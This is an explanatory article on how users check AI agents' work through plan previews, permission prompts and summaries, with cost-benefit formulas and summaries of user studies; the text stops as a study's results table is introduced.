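# How users verify what AI agents do: plan previews, intervention points and post-task summaries

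## What does it mean for a user to verify an agent's work?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions in software, such as clicking, running commands or sending messages. A user who delegates a task to an agent still has to verify the work, which means finding out whether the agent did it correctly and without causing damage along the way. The user can do this before the agent acts, by reading its plan; while it acts, by approving single actions or watching the screen; and after it finishes, by reading its summary and looking at the evidence. Each of these checks takes time, and users usually delegate tasks to save time.

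Agents have only recently become everyday products. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), until a couple of years earlier the public could use AI models only as chatbots, which answer questions. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork now write and run code, manage files and carry out tasks across several applications.

### How an agent works

Anthropic defines an agent as a model that decides how to reach the user's goal instead of following a fixed script. It works in a loop, in which it reads the situation, takes a step and reads the result before choosing the next step. The language model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies tools such as a browser or file editor, runs whichever tool the model picks, and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next choice. *How Claude Code works*,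 Anthropic's manual for its coding agent, illustrates the loop with a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. The user specified none of these steps, and a different error message might have led to different ones.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that, on short tasks that start from a single prompt, an agent stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. That judgment can be wrong. The agent can also lose part of the request. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task fills that space, Claude Code summarizes the earlier conversation. Anthropic warns that the summary may leave out detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

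### Why checking an agent differs from checking an answer

Suppose a user asks an agent to book her trip to a conference in Lisbon, flight and hotel, for less than €900. The agent looks up the conference dates, searches for flights, picks one, finds a hotel for the matching nights, pays for both with her card and emails the itinerary to a colleague. If she had asked a chatbot which flight to take, she would have received only text, and a mistake in it would have had no effect until she acted on it.

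Suppose the agent took the dates from an outdated conference page. Every later step relies on those dates. The flight lands the evening before the supposed opening, the hotel nights match the flight, and the total comes to €870. If she compares the hotel booking with the flight booking, she finds no mismatch, because both contain the same error. To catch it, she has to check the step where the agent read the dates, or compare the result with something outside the agent's work, such as her own calendar.

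The agent has also changed things outside the conversation. An irreversible action is one whose effects can't be undone, or can be undone only with great effort or expense, such as paying for a non-refundable fare or sending the email to the colleague. A reversible action can be undone easily. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can restore the old version, but Anthropic notes that it cannot do the same for actions on remote systems such as databases. Whether an action is reversible often depends on time. A hotel booking with free cancellation until Thursday becomes irreversible after that, so the user has to notice any mistake before the deadline.

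She did not see any of this happen, either. She has the trace, the record of the agent's steps that the product shows her: text, screenshots, commands and their results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user can correct an agent only after finding the error, and so depends on how well the trace exposes it. In its example, which is similar to the Lisbon trip, an agent buys museum tickets. The user can edit the plan to prefer the museum's official site, take over the browser if the agent struggles, and approve the payment. These controls don't help if the user doesn't notice that the tickets are for the wrong day.

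### Before, during and after

Before the agent acts, the Lisbon traveller can read a plan preview, a statement of what the agent intends to do, and approve or edit it. Changes take almost no effort at this point, but the plan contains few facts. The agent has not yet searched for flights, so it cannot tell her that the only cheap one leaves at 5:40 a.m.

Intervention points are moments during the task when the user can approve, refuse, correct, take over or stop. The most valuable one comes just before payment, when the flight, hotel and price are all known but she hasn't spent any money. One kind of intervention point is the permission prompt, a request to approve a specific action before it runs. Adding more prompts does not necessarily improve safety. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue.

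Afterwards she gets a post-task summary, the agent's account of what it did and found. By then every fact is available, but the agent has already spent the money. The user learns more as the task goes on and has less power to change the outcome, so no single moment is right for catching every kind of error.

Each check takes the user's time and attention and can delay the task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that when an agent communicates poorly, people either check less or spend longer checking than they would have spent doing the task themselves. Whether a check is worthwhile depends partly on its detection rate, the share of real errors or dangerous actions that a reviewer notices when shown them.

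In the same researchers' first study, twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, a research interface for an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. For six participants, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of them noticed, a detection rate of 50 per cent on a very small count, but none of the three went on to find the right answer. Noticing an error therefore does not guarantee that a user will correct it. The detection rate also excludes false alarms, so a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100 per cent.

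Overreliance means accepting an agent's output or action when it is wrong. One participant in the aquarium task saw that the agent was not on the official website but decided to trust it anyway. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at that task ended in a wrong answer. In a second study, the most common reason participants gave for accepting incorrect answers was that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

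### Did it do what I asked, and do I still want that?

To verify an agent's work, a user checks whether the agent did what she asked and whether what she asked for is what she wants now that she can see the result. If the agent books the 5:40 flight for €870, it has followed the traveller's instruction exactly, but she may realise only then that she would pay another €60 for a later flight so she could sleep.

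Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw this happen repeatedly. Five participants added items after seeing a restaurant's menu, and some changed the output format they had first requested. One who had asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site received five of the six and judged that good enough. In the aquarium task, ticket prices varied by day. The original request didn't say which price to use, because nobody making it knew that prices varied. Of the three people who noticed, one wanted the average price, one the maximum and one the weekend price.

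The distinction affects who can check the work. A colleague or another program could in principle compare the booking with the request, but only the traveller can say whether she minds getting up at four. The researchers conclude that user review is likely to remain important even as models improve. That seems right for judging whether the user wants the result, but it gives no reason to think that users are good at checking whether the result matches the request. The distinction also complicates counting errors, because a study that scores results against the original wording will count some changes of mind as agent failures and will pass some results that the user no longer wants.

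### What happens to people who supervise machines

Engineers had to think about supervising automatic systems long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined process plants and flight decks where a computer handled normal operation while a human operator monitored it and took over when something went wrong. She argued that automation damages the operator's ability to do either job. An experienced operator who can bring a plant to a new level with a few smooth actions may overshoot and have to correct after a period of only monitoring. These errors are especially harmful during a takeover, when the process is usually already behaving abnormally. The operator also knows less about the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who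 has to intervene suddenly has had no such time.

Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that a company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. When the computer takes in more variables and works faster than the operator can, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

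Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested part of this by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies coded rules of expertise. When the system failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris attributed this poorer grasp mostly to a shift from active to passive processing, because people think less about decisions they receive than about decisions they make. The effect depended on how much control the person kept, and a follow-up, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. Letting users edit an agent's plan or choose between two flights applies the same idea. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going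 strong at 30*, examined three technology-dependent domains and found that the machines were faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

Only some of this applies to a person using a booking agent. The half-hour limit for quiet displays is a weak guide, because a trip takes minutes to book and the trace is full of activity. The problem of lacking a feel for the situation carries over well, because the typical user does something else while the agent works and comes back to a finished task. Bainbridge's point about competence applies more to someone who delegates a task because she could not do it herself, since her position is much closer to the plant operator's. It applies less to a traveller who delegates because she is busy and can judge a departure time as well as any machine.

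### How experienced developers check agents

Most research on human oversight of AI is conceptual or relies on artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) instead draws on interviews with 17 software developers who use coding agents in their jobs. Thirteen had programmed for seven years or more, and 12 used agents daily. The sample was narrow because 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and confidentiality agreements had made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The Microsoft developers came from separate teams and the five outsiders described similar experiences, but most participants worked at well-resourced firms with generous usage limits and good tools. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and recorded what developers said they did, but the study did not measure the errors they caught.

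The authors found four forms of oversight work, two of which happen before the agent starts. The first, *a priori control*, sets limits in advance through settings and standing instructions. One manager kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while others left everything at the default. For the Lisbon trip, a spending cap on the card would be such a limit. The second, *co-planning*, means working out the approach with the agent. Developers drafted designs with it, split large tasks into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to show what they wanted. They did this because a design is easier to change than finished code, although they often could not tell beforehand how much detail the agent needed.

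*Real-time monitoring*, watching the agent and stepping in, was rare. Most participants never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and they relied on crude signs such as an unusually long run. Two found that correcting an agent halfway was unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Short tasks probably explain much of the lack of monitoring. On production software, people usually delegated jobs that took the agent from a few dozen seconds to a minute, which gave them little reason to watch. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how people monitor agents that run for hours.

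The developers said the most about *post hoc review*, checking the result afterwards. One read and approved every line of code for a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was slow because they had not written the code themselves. Each correction added another full review to the work of verifying a task, since the agent might have changed other parts of the code as well. The interviewers had asked separately about work before, during and after the agent's run, which shaped the fourfold division. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the division an organizing device.

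The developers coped with this load by taking shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, skimmed its output and explanations for anything odd, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. The habits may be necessary, but a shortcut is only as reliable as the connection between what the developer checks and what matters. Several participants made this point about tests. One would stop reading the code only if a human took full responsibility for the tests and the specification captured everything the product manager or designer wanted. When the agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding of the request into both, and the tests may still pass. Similarly, an airline's confirmation email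 shows a traveller that a booking exists, but not whether the date is right.

The last shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the user did not know well. One developer said that she usually had to trust the model when it used an unfamiliar library. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents that read the same outdated conference page will give the same wrong date. A third had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit". By his own account he could not judge Go code, which puts him close to the position of Bainbridge's operator.

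## When is a check worth what it costs?

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed read every line of some programs and barely looked at others. Both habits can be sensible, because a check is worth making only if the harm from the errors it catches would outweigh the effort of checking. For a single action, this comparison takes one line of arithmetic. For a task with many steps, the user also has to decide where to check, since an error found late may force the agent to repeat most of its work.

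### One check of one action

A check of one action pays when

q × d × L > c

Here q is the probability that the action is wrong, d is the detection rate, L is the loss the user avoids by catching the error, and c is the cost of the review. The left side is the loss the check prevents on average. Halving the detection rate therefore lowers the value of a check as much as halving the probability that the action is wrong.

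Suppose the Lisbon traveller's agent is about to pay €870 (L) for a non-refundable flight and hotel. She values her time at €30 an hour and needs a minute to compare the dates with her calendar, so c is €0.50. If the agent gets such bookings wrong 2 per cent of the time (q) and she catches half of the errors (d), the check saves her 0.02 × 0.5 × €870, or €8.70, on average. If she spends the same minute approving a flight search, where a mistake would cause a delay worth perhaps €1 to her, she saves one cent on average. The check before payment is worth making unless q falls below c ÷ (d × L), about 1 in 870.

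Quality engineers have long used a version of this rule. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, describes how the statistician W. E. Deming applied it to factories in 1986. Deming divided the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. A factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above that ratio, and none otherwise. This is the same inequality for a perfect inspector, where d equals 1. Baudin finds no fault with the logic but notes that the cost of accepting a defect is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. L is just as hard to estimate when an agent might send an email to the wrong person.

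Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a version with imperfect detection for chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. It adds one factor because checking incoming work is wasted if the next agent then makes a new mistake. Their main experiments use simulated numbers, so they test the mathematics, not how real agents behave.

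The user may also reject an action that was correct. If she does this with probability f, and each false alarm costs her F, the condition becomes

q × d × L > c + (1 − q) × f × F

Suppose the traveller wrongly rejects one correct booking in twenty, and each rejection costs her €10 because the fare rises while the agent searches again. This adds about €0.49 to the cost of every check. At a 2 per cent error rate, the check saves €8.70 and costs €0.99, so it is still clearly worthwhile. At 0.1 per cent, it saves about €0.44 and costs about €1.00, half of it from false alarms. False alarms matter more as agents improve, because almost everything the user reviews is then correct.

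The detection rate depends partly on how thoroughly the user checks. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the cost of verification as rising with its depth. A quick look finds the obvious errors, but finding the rest may require recomputing a result, consulting outside sources or asking an expert. The traveller can compare dates in one minute, but she might need another four to find out whether the conference page is out of date. Those four minutes cost her €2, so the extra check is worthwhile only if it raises her detection rate by at least 12 percentage points.

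Approval fatigue also lowers the detection rate, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that time pressure can do the same. If a series of trivial prompts lowered the traveller's detection rate at the payment step from 50 to 30 per cent, she would lose €3.48 on average, on top of the time spent answering them. The benefit of a prompt therefore has to outweigh both the time it takes and any attention it draws away from later prompts.

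A check is worth nothing if its result cannot change what happens next. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that a question an agent asks its user has no information value if the answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions. Similarly, a user who would click "approve" whatever appeared on the screen has a detection rate of zero, so her check has no value.

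### When should software interrupt the user?

The reasoning behind the inequality comes from decision theory. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to software that must decide whether to interrupt someone. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that analyzed the email a user had open and offered to schedule any meeting mentioned in it. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability p that the user wanted this help.

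Horvitz considered four outcomes, since the program either acts or does nothing, and the user either wants the action or does not. Each outcome has a utility, a measure of its value to the user on a scale from zero to one. The expected utility of acting is

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

and the formula for doing nothing has the same form. Acting is the better choice when p is above the threshold at which the two are equal. If a is what the user gains from an action she wants and b is what she loses from one she doesn't, that threshold is b ÷ (a + b). The threshold changes with the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it opens one. When she is in a hurry, a missed chance to help costs more, and the threshold falls.

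He then added the option of asking. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but worse than doing what the user wanted. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if she doesn't. In the same two cases, doing nothing is worth 0.3 and 0.8, and asking is worth 0.9 and 0.6. Doing nothing is then best when p, the probability that she wants the action, is below 25 per cent. Acting is best above about 86 per cent, and the program should ask in between. LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

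An agent about to take a risky step faces a similar choice. If it acts without asking, the user's expected loss is q × L. If it asks first, the check adds c and she still suffers the loss from errors she misses, so her expected loss is c + q × (1 − d) × L. Asking has the lower expected loss exactly when q × d × L exceeds c. The detection rate, d, doesn't appear in Horvitz's analysis. It mattered little for LookOut, because people generally know whether they want to schedule a meeting, but a user approving an unfamiliar command may not know whether it is safe.

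*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents that receive vague requests. The agent estimates how likely each interpretation is, simulates the possible answers to a question, and calculates how much those answers would improve its best action. It asks only if the expected improvement exceeds a fixed penalty per question. In the tests, a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as guessing an animal, so the same uncertainty justified more questions when making a diagnosis. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers chose the penalty themselves, and an agent using the method with real people would need a realistic estimate of how much an interruption burdens them.

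A simpler approach is to give the agent a fixed number of interruptions per session. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compared such a budget with a threshold rule adapted from Dong and colleagues. When both made about the same number of requests, the threshold rule earned 4.5 fewer reward points. The adapted rule measured how much a question would reduce uncertainty but left out the stakes, L, which may explain some of the gap. The comparison also did not test the original method in its original setting.

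### From one action to a sequence of steps

The discussion so far covers single decisions. In a long task, an error can take more work to fix the later the user finds it, because every step the agent took after the error may have to be redone. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for the best places to put confirmation points, which are scheduled pauses for the user to check whether the work so far is correct.

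The researchers began by watching eight people supervise real agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, copying invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Participants also disliked checking everything, and one said that in that case, "I'd rather do it myself". One agent let users take over its screen while it worked, but six participants said this kind of control still left them unsure when to look.

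Participants mostly followed the same four steps when dealing with errors. They first compared the final screen with what they expected, which Zhou and colleagues call confirmation. If something was wrong, they went through the history from the beginning to find the first bad step (diagnosis). They then told the agent how to fix it (correction) and waited while it repeated the work from that step onwards (redo). Of the 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. But two experienced Overcooked players jumped straight to the moments they suspected, and in two invoice trials, participants downloaded the spreadsheet and fixed it themselves.

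Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for the expected time to finish a task. Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step i is right, and the next confirmation point comes after step j. The expected remaining time is

T[i,j] = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × { diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1) }

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. The terms are as follows:

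- confirm is the time the user needs to decide whether the work is right at step j.
- P(no error) is the probability that the agent gets all the steps from i + 1 to j right, which is the product of their individual success probabilities.
- V(j) is the expected time to finish from step j if the user checks at the best possible points from there on. It is the smallest value of T[j,k] over all possible next confirmation points k.
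- P(first error at m) is the probability that the agent gets every step before m right and then fails at m.
- diagnose is the time to inspect the steps one by one from i + 1 to m.
- correct is the time to explain the fix to the agent.
- redo is the time the agent needs to repeat steps m to j.
- V(m − 1) is the expected time to finish from the last correct step. The formula needs it because the agent may fail again on the second attempt.

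Dynamic programming finds the best schedule of checks by solving smaller parts of the problem first. The program starts at the end, because the user always confirms the last step and no time remains to be counted after that. It finds the best schedule for the last step alone, then for the last two, and so on back to the start. At each stage it has already calculated how long everything afterward will take, so it only has to compare the possible positions of the next check. Correction time doesn't affect the comparison, because the user has to correct every error wherever she finds it. Operations researchers used the same method decades earlier to decide where a production line needs inspectors, as in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*.

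### A task with two steps

A two-step task is small enough to work out by hand with Zhou and colleagues' formula, though they do not give this example. The agent gets each step right with probability 0.7. Confirming takes one minute, as does inspecting a step during diagnosis, and repeating a step takes r minutes. The example leaves out correction time. The user can check either after each step or only at the end.

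| First attempt | Probability | Check only at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps right | 0.49 | confirm once | confirm twice |
| Step 1 wrong | 0.30 | confirm once, inspect one step, redo two steps | confirm once, inspect one step, redo one step |
| Only step 2 wrong | 0.21 | confirm once, inspect two steps, redo one step | confirm twice, inspect one step, redo one step |

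Start with the case where only step 2 is left, and call the expected time B. The user confirms, and with probability 0.3 she has to diagnose, wait for the redo and begin again, so

B = 1 + 0.3 × (1 + r + B)

If r is 1, B comes to 2.29 minutes. Checking after each step means going through this twice, which takes 4.57 minutes. For a single check at the end, call the expected time A:

A = 1 + 0.3 × (1 + 2r + A) + 0.21 × (2 + r + B)

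This gives 4.30 minutes, so the single check is slightly faster. If the agent needs five minutes to repeat a step, checking after each step is faster, taking 8.00 minutes compared with 9.44 for the single check. The two schedules take the same time when repeating a step takes about 1.63 minutes.

In these totals, the user keeps to the same schedule after an error. In Zhou and colleagues' formula, she can switch to the better schedule, which lowers the slower option's total to 4.49 minutes in the first case and 9.01 in the second, but the order and the crossover stay the same.

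Checking after step 1 saves r minutes of redo when step 1 is wrong, and one minute of diagnosis when only step 2 is wrong. It adds a minute of confirmation when step 1 is right. The early check therefore saves time on average when 0.3 × r + 0.21 is greater than 0.7, which explains the crossover in the table. This is the same as the single-check inequality, with the wasted work as the loss. In a longer task, an error in the first step can waste all the steps after it, so early checks are usually more useful than late ones.

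### An experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community. The participants supervised a simulated agent, which let the researchers set its speed and choose where it made errors. The tasks were shopping from a list (8 steps), editing an image (12 steps) and playing Overcooked (16 steps). Participants did each task twice, once with the model's confirmation points and once with a single check at the end. The confirmation and diagnosis times came from a pilot study with ten people.

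The scheduled checks reduced the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.54 per cent. The saving was 17.44 per cent for shopping, 15.64 per cent for Overcooked and 7.46 per cent for image editing. It depended heavily on where the error was. Participants saved about 29 per cent of the time when the agent failed early and about 2 per cent when it failed in the middle, but took 4.5 per cent longer when it failed late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81 per cent) preferred the scheduled checks, and seven preferred a single check at the end. Participants said they didn't know where to start looking when they discovered an error only at the end.

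The 13.54 per cent figure applies to tasks in which something goes wrong. It comes from 144 pairs of trials, three per participant, with an error at the same place in both trials of a pair. Each participant also had one trial without an error, but under only one of the two schedules. Zhou and colleagues set the agent's accuracy per step at 87.5 per cent for shopping, 91 per cent for image editing and 93 per cent for Overcooked. At those rates, the agent would complete about a third of its tasks without a mistake, and extra checks on those tasks only add time. The average saving over all tasks would therefore be smaller.

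Nearly all of the 36 seconds saved was also waiting time, in which the participant would have looked at a screen that read "Agent is working" while the agent repeated work. The agent's work took up 78 per cent of the average trial, confirmation 13 per cent and diagnosis 9 per cent. Scheduled checks shortened diagnosis by 17 per cent, or only about four seconds, and participants spent more time confirming. Someone who answers email while the agent works loses much less from a redo, and each extra check interrupts her. In the two-step example, this means a smaller r and a greater burden of confirming, and both favour checking at the end. The experiment is good evidence about people who watch an agent work, but weaker evidence about people who delegate a task and leave.

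The exact positions of the checks seem to matter less than their number. Zhou and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations of each of several schedules that placed checks at random. Very few checks led to long redos, and very many took too long to answer. The best random schedules used the same number of checks as the model's schedule and were only slightly slower. *RippleCP* (2026) found that extra checkpoints can also quickly lose their value when they are save points, which a coding agent can return to after a failure. The first save point saved 100.0 seconds per task, but a second one placed one step later added 1.1 seconds. Users don't review anything at a save point, so the result only illustrates how little a second checkpoint helps when the agent has done little work since the first.

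### What if the user misses the error?

The formula assumes that users always recognize an error at a confirmation point, but even in the formative study, participants missed an error in 5 of the 40 trials. In three of these trials, all in Overcooked, they saw that something had gone wrong but expected the agent to fix it later, so they overlooked the original mistake. The agent's labels could also mislead, as when one step read "click July 4th" but the screenshot showed July 9th.

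Missed errors make intermediate checks less valuable. Suppose the user in the two-step example catches only half of the errors at the first confirmation point, but catches and traces all of them at the end. The crossover rises from 1.63 to about 4.27 minutes, so the early check is worthwhile only if the agent's steps are much slower. Even this figure is optimistic, because the formula treats everything before a confirmed step as correct. A user who follows it starts looking for the error after the last step she approved and won't find one she has already let through, so a mistaken approval can be worse than no check.

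In factory research, *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* similarly found that, under certain conditions, a known, constant error rate significantly changes both the best number of inspection stations and their best locations. Day-to-day variation in an inspector's performance made little difference. For agents, this suggests that a schedule of checks based on a rough average detection rate would clearly improve on one that assumes users catch every error. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* had already included imperfect inspection in the dynamic programme, so the same extension is feasible for agents.

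Imperfect checks can still limit how far errors spread. In Anand and Singh's model, each stage makes a new error with some probability and may inherit one from the stage before. If the rate of new errors is 5 per cent and checks catch half of the inherited ones, about 9.5 per cent of the work is wrong in the long run. With perfect checks the figure is 5 per cent, and without checks it eventually reaches 100 per cent. Anand and Singh caution that results that assume independent errors may not hold when failures are correlated. A traveller who overlooks a wrong date because the flight and hotel dates match will probably overlook it at the next check for the same reason.

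The formula also requires a clear difference between right and wrong. In one hotel task, the agent chose a room that cost slightly more but had better transport links. Participants could not easily call this an error, and no schedule of checks would help them decide whether it was one.

### More accurate agents and irreversible actions

As agents become more accurate, the best schedule has fewer checks. Zhou and colleagues varied the per-step success rate in a 16-step image-editing task. At 70 per cent or below, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell rapidly above 80 per cent, and at 99 per cent only the final check was left. The same is true of the two-step example. If confirming and diagnosing take one minute each, the early check saves time only when repeating a step takes longer than 1.63 minutes at 70 per cent accuracy, 8.1 minutes at 90 per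 cent and 98 minutes at 99 per cent.

The accuracy figures in the experiment came from trial runs of older agents, and Zhou and colleagues cite models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 as examples of how often agents fail. A more reliable agent would need fewer pauses than the participants saw. Accuracy can also vary within a task. When the researchers simulated a task with four unreliable steps in the middle, the best schedule had more of its checks there.

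This conclusion assumes that mistakes waste only time, so it fails when a step is irreversible. Suppose step 1 of the two-step task is finding the conference dates and step 2 is paying for a non-refundable trip. Each step is 99 per cent reliable, and every confirmation, inspection and redo takes one minute. A check between the steps clearly takes more time than it saves. But if the dates are wrong, the traveller also loses money on the trip. If her time is worth €30 an hour, the check is worthwhile when a wrong payment would cost her more than about €49, and this one would cost her €870.

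Users need to check a payment before the agent makes it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that attention should go to the moments before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, and that a checkpoint after a payment is made or a message is delivered "records consent too late". Zhou and colleagues' formula partly captures this. If repeating the payment step carries a very high penalty, the best schedule will tend to put a check just before it, which catches wrong dates from earlier steps. But in the formula, the user sees each step only after the agent has taken it, so a confirmation point can't stop the agent from typing the wrong amount into the payment form. For that, the user needs a permission prompt that shows the exact payment before it goes through. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that time is too narrow a measure, and they suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes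 actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

A user might still want to drop such a check once an agent has proved itself. Zhou and colleagues propose starting with an estimate of the agent's accuracy from benchmarks and updating it after each success or failure. Participants' own impressions were unreliable, since many thought the shopping task was trivial although agents often failed at it. Baudin describes a rule from the mathematician Laplace for a user who starts with no prior information, in which the estimated chance of failure after n successes in a row is 1 ÷ (n + 2). After 50 flawless bookings, the traveller would put the chance of an error at about 1.9 per cent. Her check before payment is worth making until that chance falls below about 1 in 870, so she would need nearly 870 flawless bookings before her own experience justified skipping it. A company with records of many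 thousands of bookings could estimate the error rate much sooner.

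## What can a user catch by reviewing a plan before the agent acts?

A check just before payment protects the Lisbon traveller's money, but by then the agent may have spent twenty minutes arranging a trip she didn't want. A plan preview lets her correct a misunderstanding before the agent starts, but only if she can see the mistake in the plan.

### How a request becomes an approved plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes how a browser agent prepares a plan for the user to review, a process the paper calls co-planning. A coordinating model first asks the user a question if the request is unclear. It then writes a plan, searching the web beforehand if necessary. Each step has a title, a description and the name of the component that will carry it out, such as the one that controls the browser. For a request to collect recent papers in a spreadsheet file, the plan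 had one step for finding the papers and another for writing the file.

The user can edit the plan directly, ask for changes in a message or tell the agent to write a new one. The agent starts only when she accepts the plan. If it later finds that the plan no longer works, it writes another and asks for approval again.

Mozannar and colleagues expected co-planning to let users notice when the agent has misread an ambiguous request and add information it lacks. In their example, the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one. They also thought the user might be better at planning the task than the agent, and that knowing the plan would let her watch the agent less closely.

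Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built Cocoa, a system for scientists that puts the plan inside a document editor. A scientist highlights a question and chooses from several proposed plans. She can then edit, add or delete steps, and assign each one to the agent or to herself. For example, she might let the agent search for papers but choose the most important ones herself. If an edit makes the later steps incoherent, Cocoa replaces them. She can run the whole plan at once or one step at a time, correcting the results and changing the remaining steps as she goes.

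### Plan modes in coding agents

Many coding agents now have a plan mode, in which the agent studies the existing code and proposes a change before making it. In the plan mode of Google's Gemini CLI, the agent can read code and consult outside sources such as databases, but it can't modify files except its own plans (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*). JetBrains' *Plan Mode* describes the plan as a design document and invites users to challenge its assumptions before the agent writes any code.

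Because these agents do their research first, their plans can contain more facts than a bare list of steps. A travel-booking agent that worked this way would search for flights before presenting its plan, so the traveller would see the 5:40 a.m. departure. But she would wait longer for the plan, and the research could be wrong.

A user who approves a plan in Claude Code also chooses how closely to supervise the work. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, she can review each edit individually or switch to auto mode, in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions in her place. If she chooses auto mode, the plan may be the last thing she reviews before the agent finishes. Before approving the plan, she can also keep planning or edit it in a text editor.

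Coding agents can sometimes change files before the user approves a plan. xAI's *Plan Mode* warns that its agent can still do this through shell commands, although it can't use its editing tools until the plan is approved. Claude Code normally blocks edits during planning, but not in terminal sessions where the user has enabled the option to bypass permission checks.

xAI recommends plan mode for unclear requirements and major restructuring, and advises users to skip it for renames, formatting and obvious bug fixes. An agent can hardly misunderstand a request to rename a file, so reading its plan would rarely catch anything.

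### Intentions and effects

A list of steps is a preview of intention, which describes what the agent plans to do. A preview of effect shows what the user will get if she approves, such as a draft email or a filled shopping basket before payment. A dry run reports what a command would change without making the changes, and a diff compares the old and new versions of a file line by line.

A diff is only a preview if the user sees it before the agent saves the change. In Manual mode, Claude Code requests approval before most edits, but in another mode it saves edits immediately and the user reviews the diff afterwards. Reviewing first matters less for a file the user can restore than for an email she can't take back.

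The Lisbon trip shows which errors each kind of preview exposes:

| Error | List of steps | Filled basket and draft email |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forgets the hotel | Visible | Visible, but only after the search |
| It plans to use a booking site she distrusts | Visible if the plan names the site | Visible if the basket names the seller |
| It takes the dates from an outdated page | Visible only if the plan gives the dates or the source | Visible if she checks her calendar |
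| The flight leaves at 5:40 a.m. | Not visible if the agent hasn't searched yet | Visible |
| The email is addressed to the wrong colleague | Visible only if the plan gives the address | Visible |
| The hotel is above a nightclub | Not visible | Probably not visible |

The list is better for catching a misunderstood request, because the agent hasn't yet wasted any work on it. If she wanted to travel by train, she can correct the agent before it fills a basket with flights. The basket is better for catching wrong facts, although it can go out of date if the fare rises before she pays.

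### An experiment with flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve an agent's work by editing its plan. The researchers analysed results from 248 people recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. Each participant did six everyday tasks in a simulated environment with an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones. The agent wrote a plan, then turned each main step into a single action, such as buying currency.

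He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group controlled neither the plan nor its execution. Another could edit, add, delete and split steps in the plan. A third supervised the execution and could approve each action, give feedback or specify a different action. The last group had both kinds of control. Participants earned a bonus of £0.05 for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

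In a small pilot study, people had rated how risky it seemed to rely on the agent for each task. The researchers scored the plans from 1 to 5. The table shows the agent's original scores and how often each group got the correct result.

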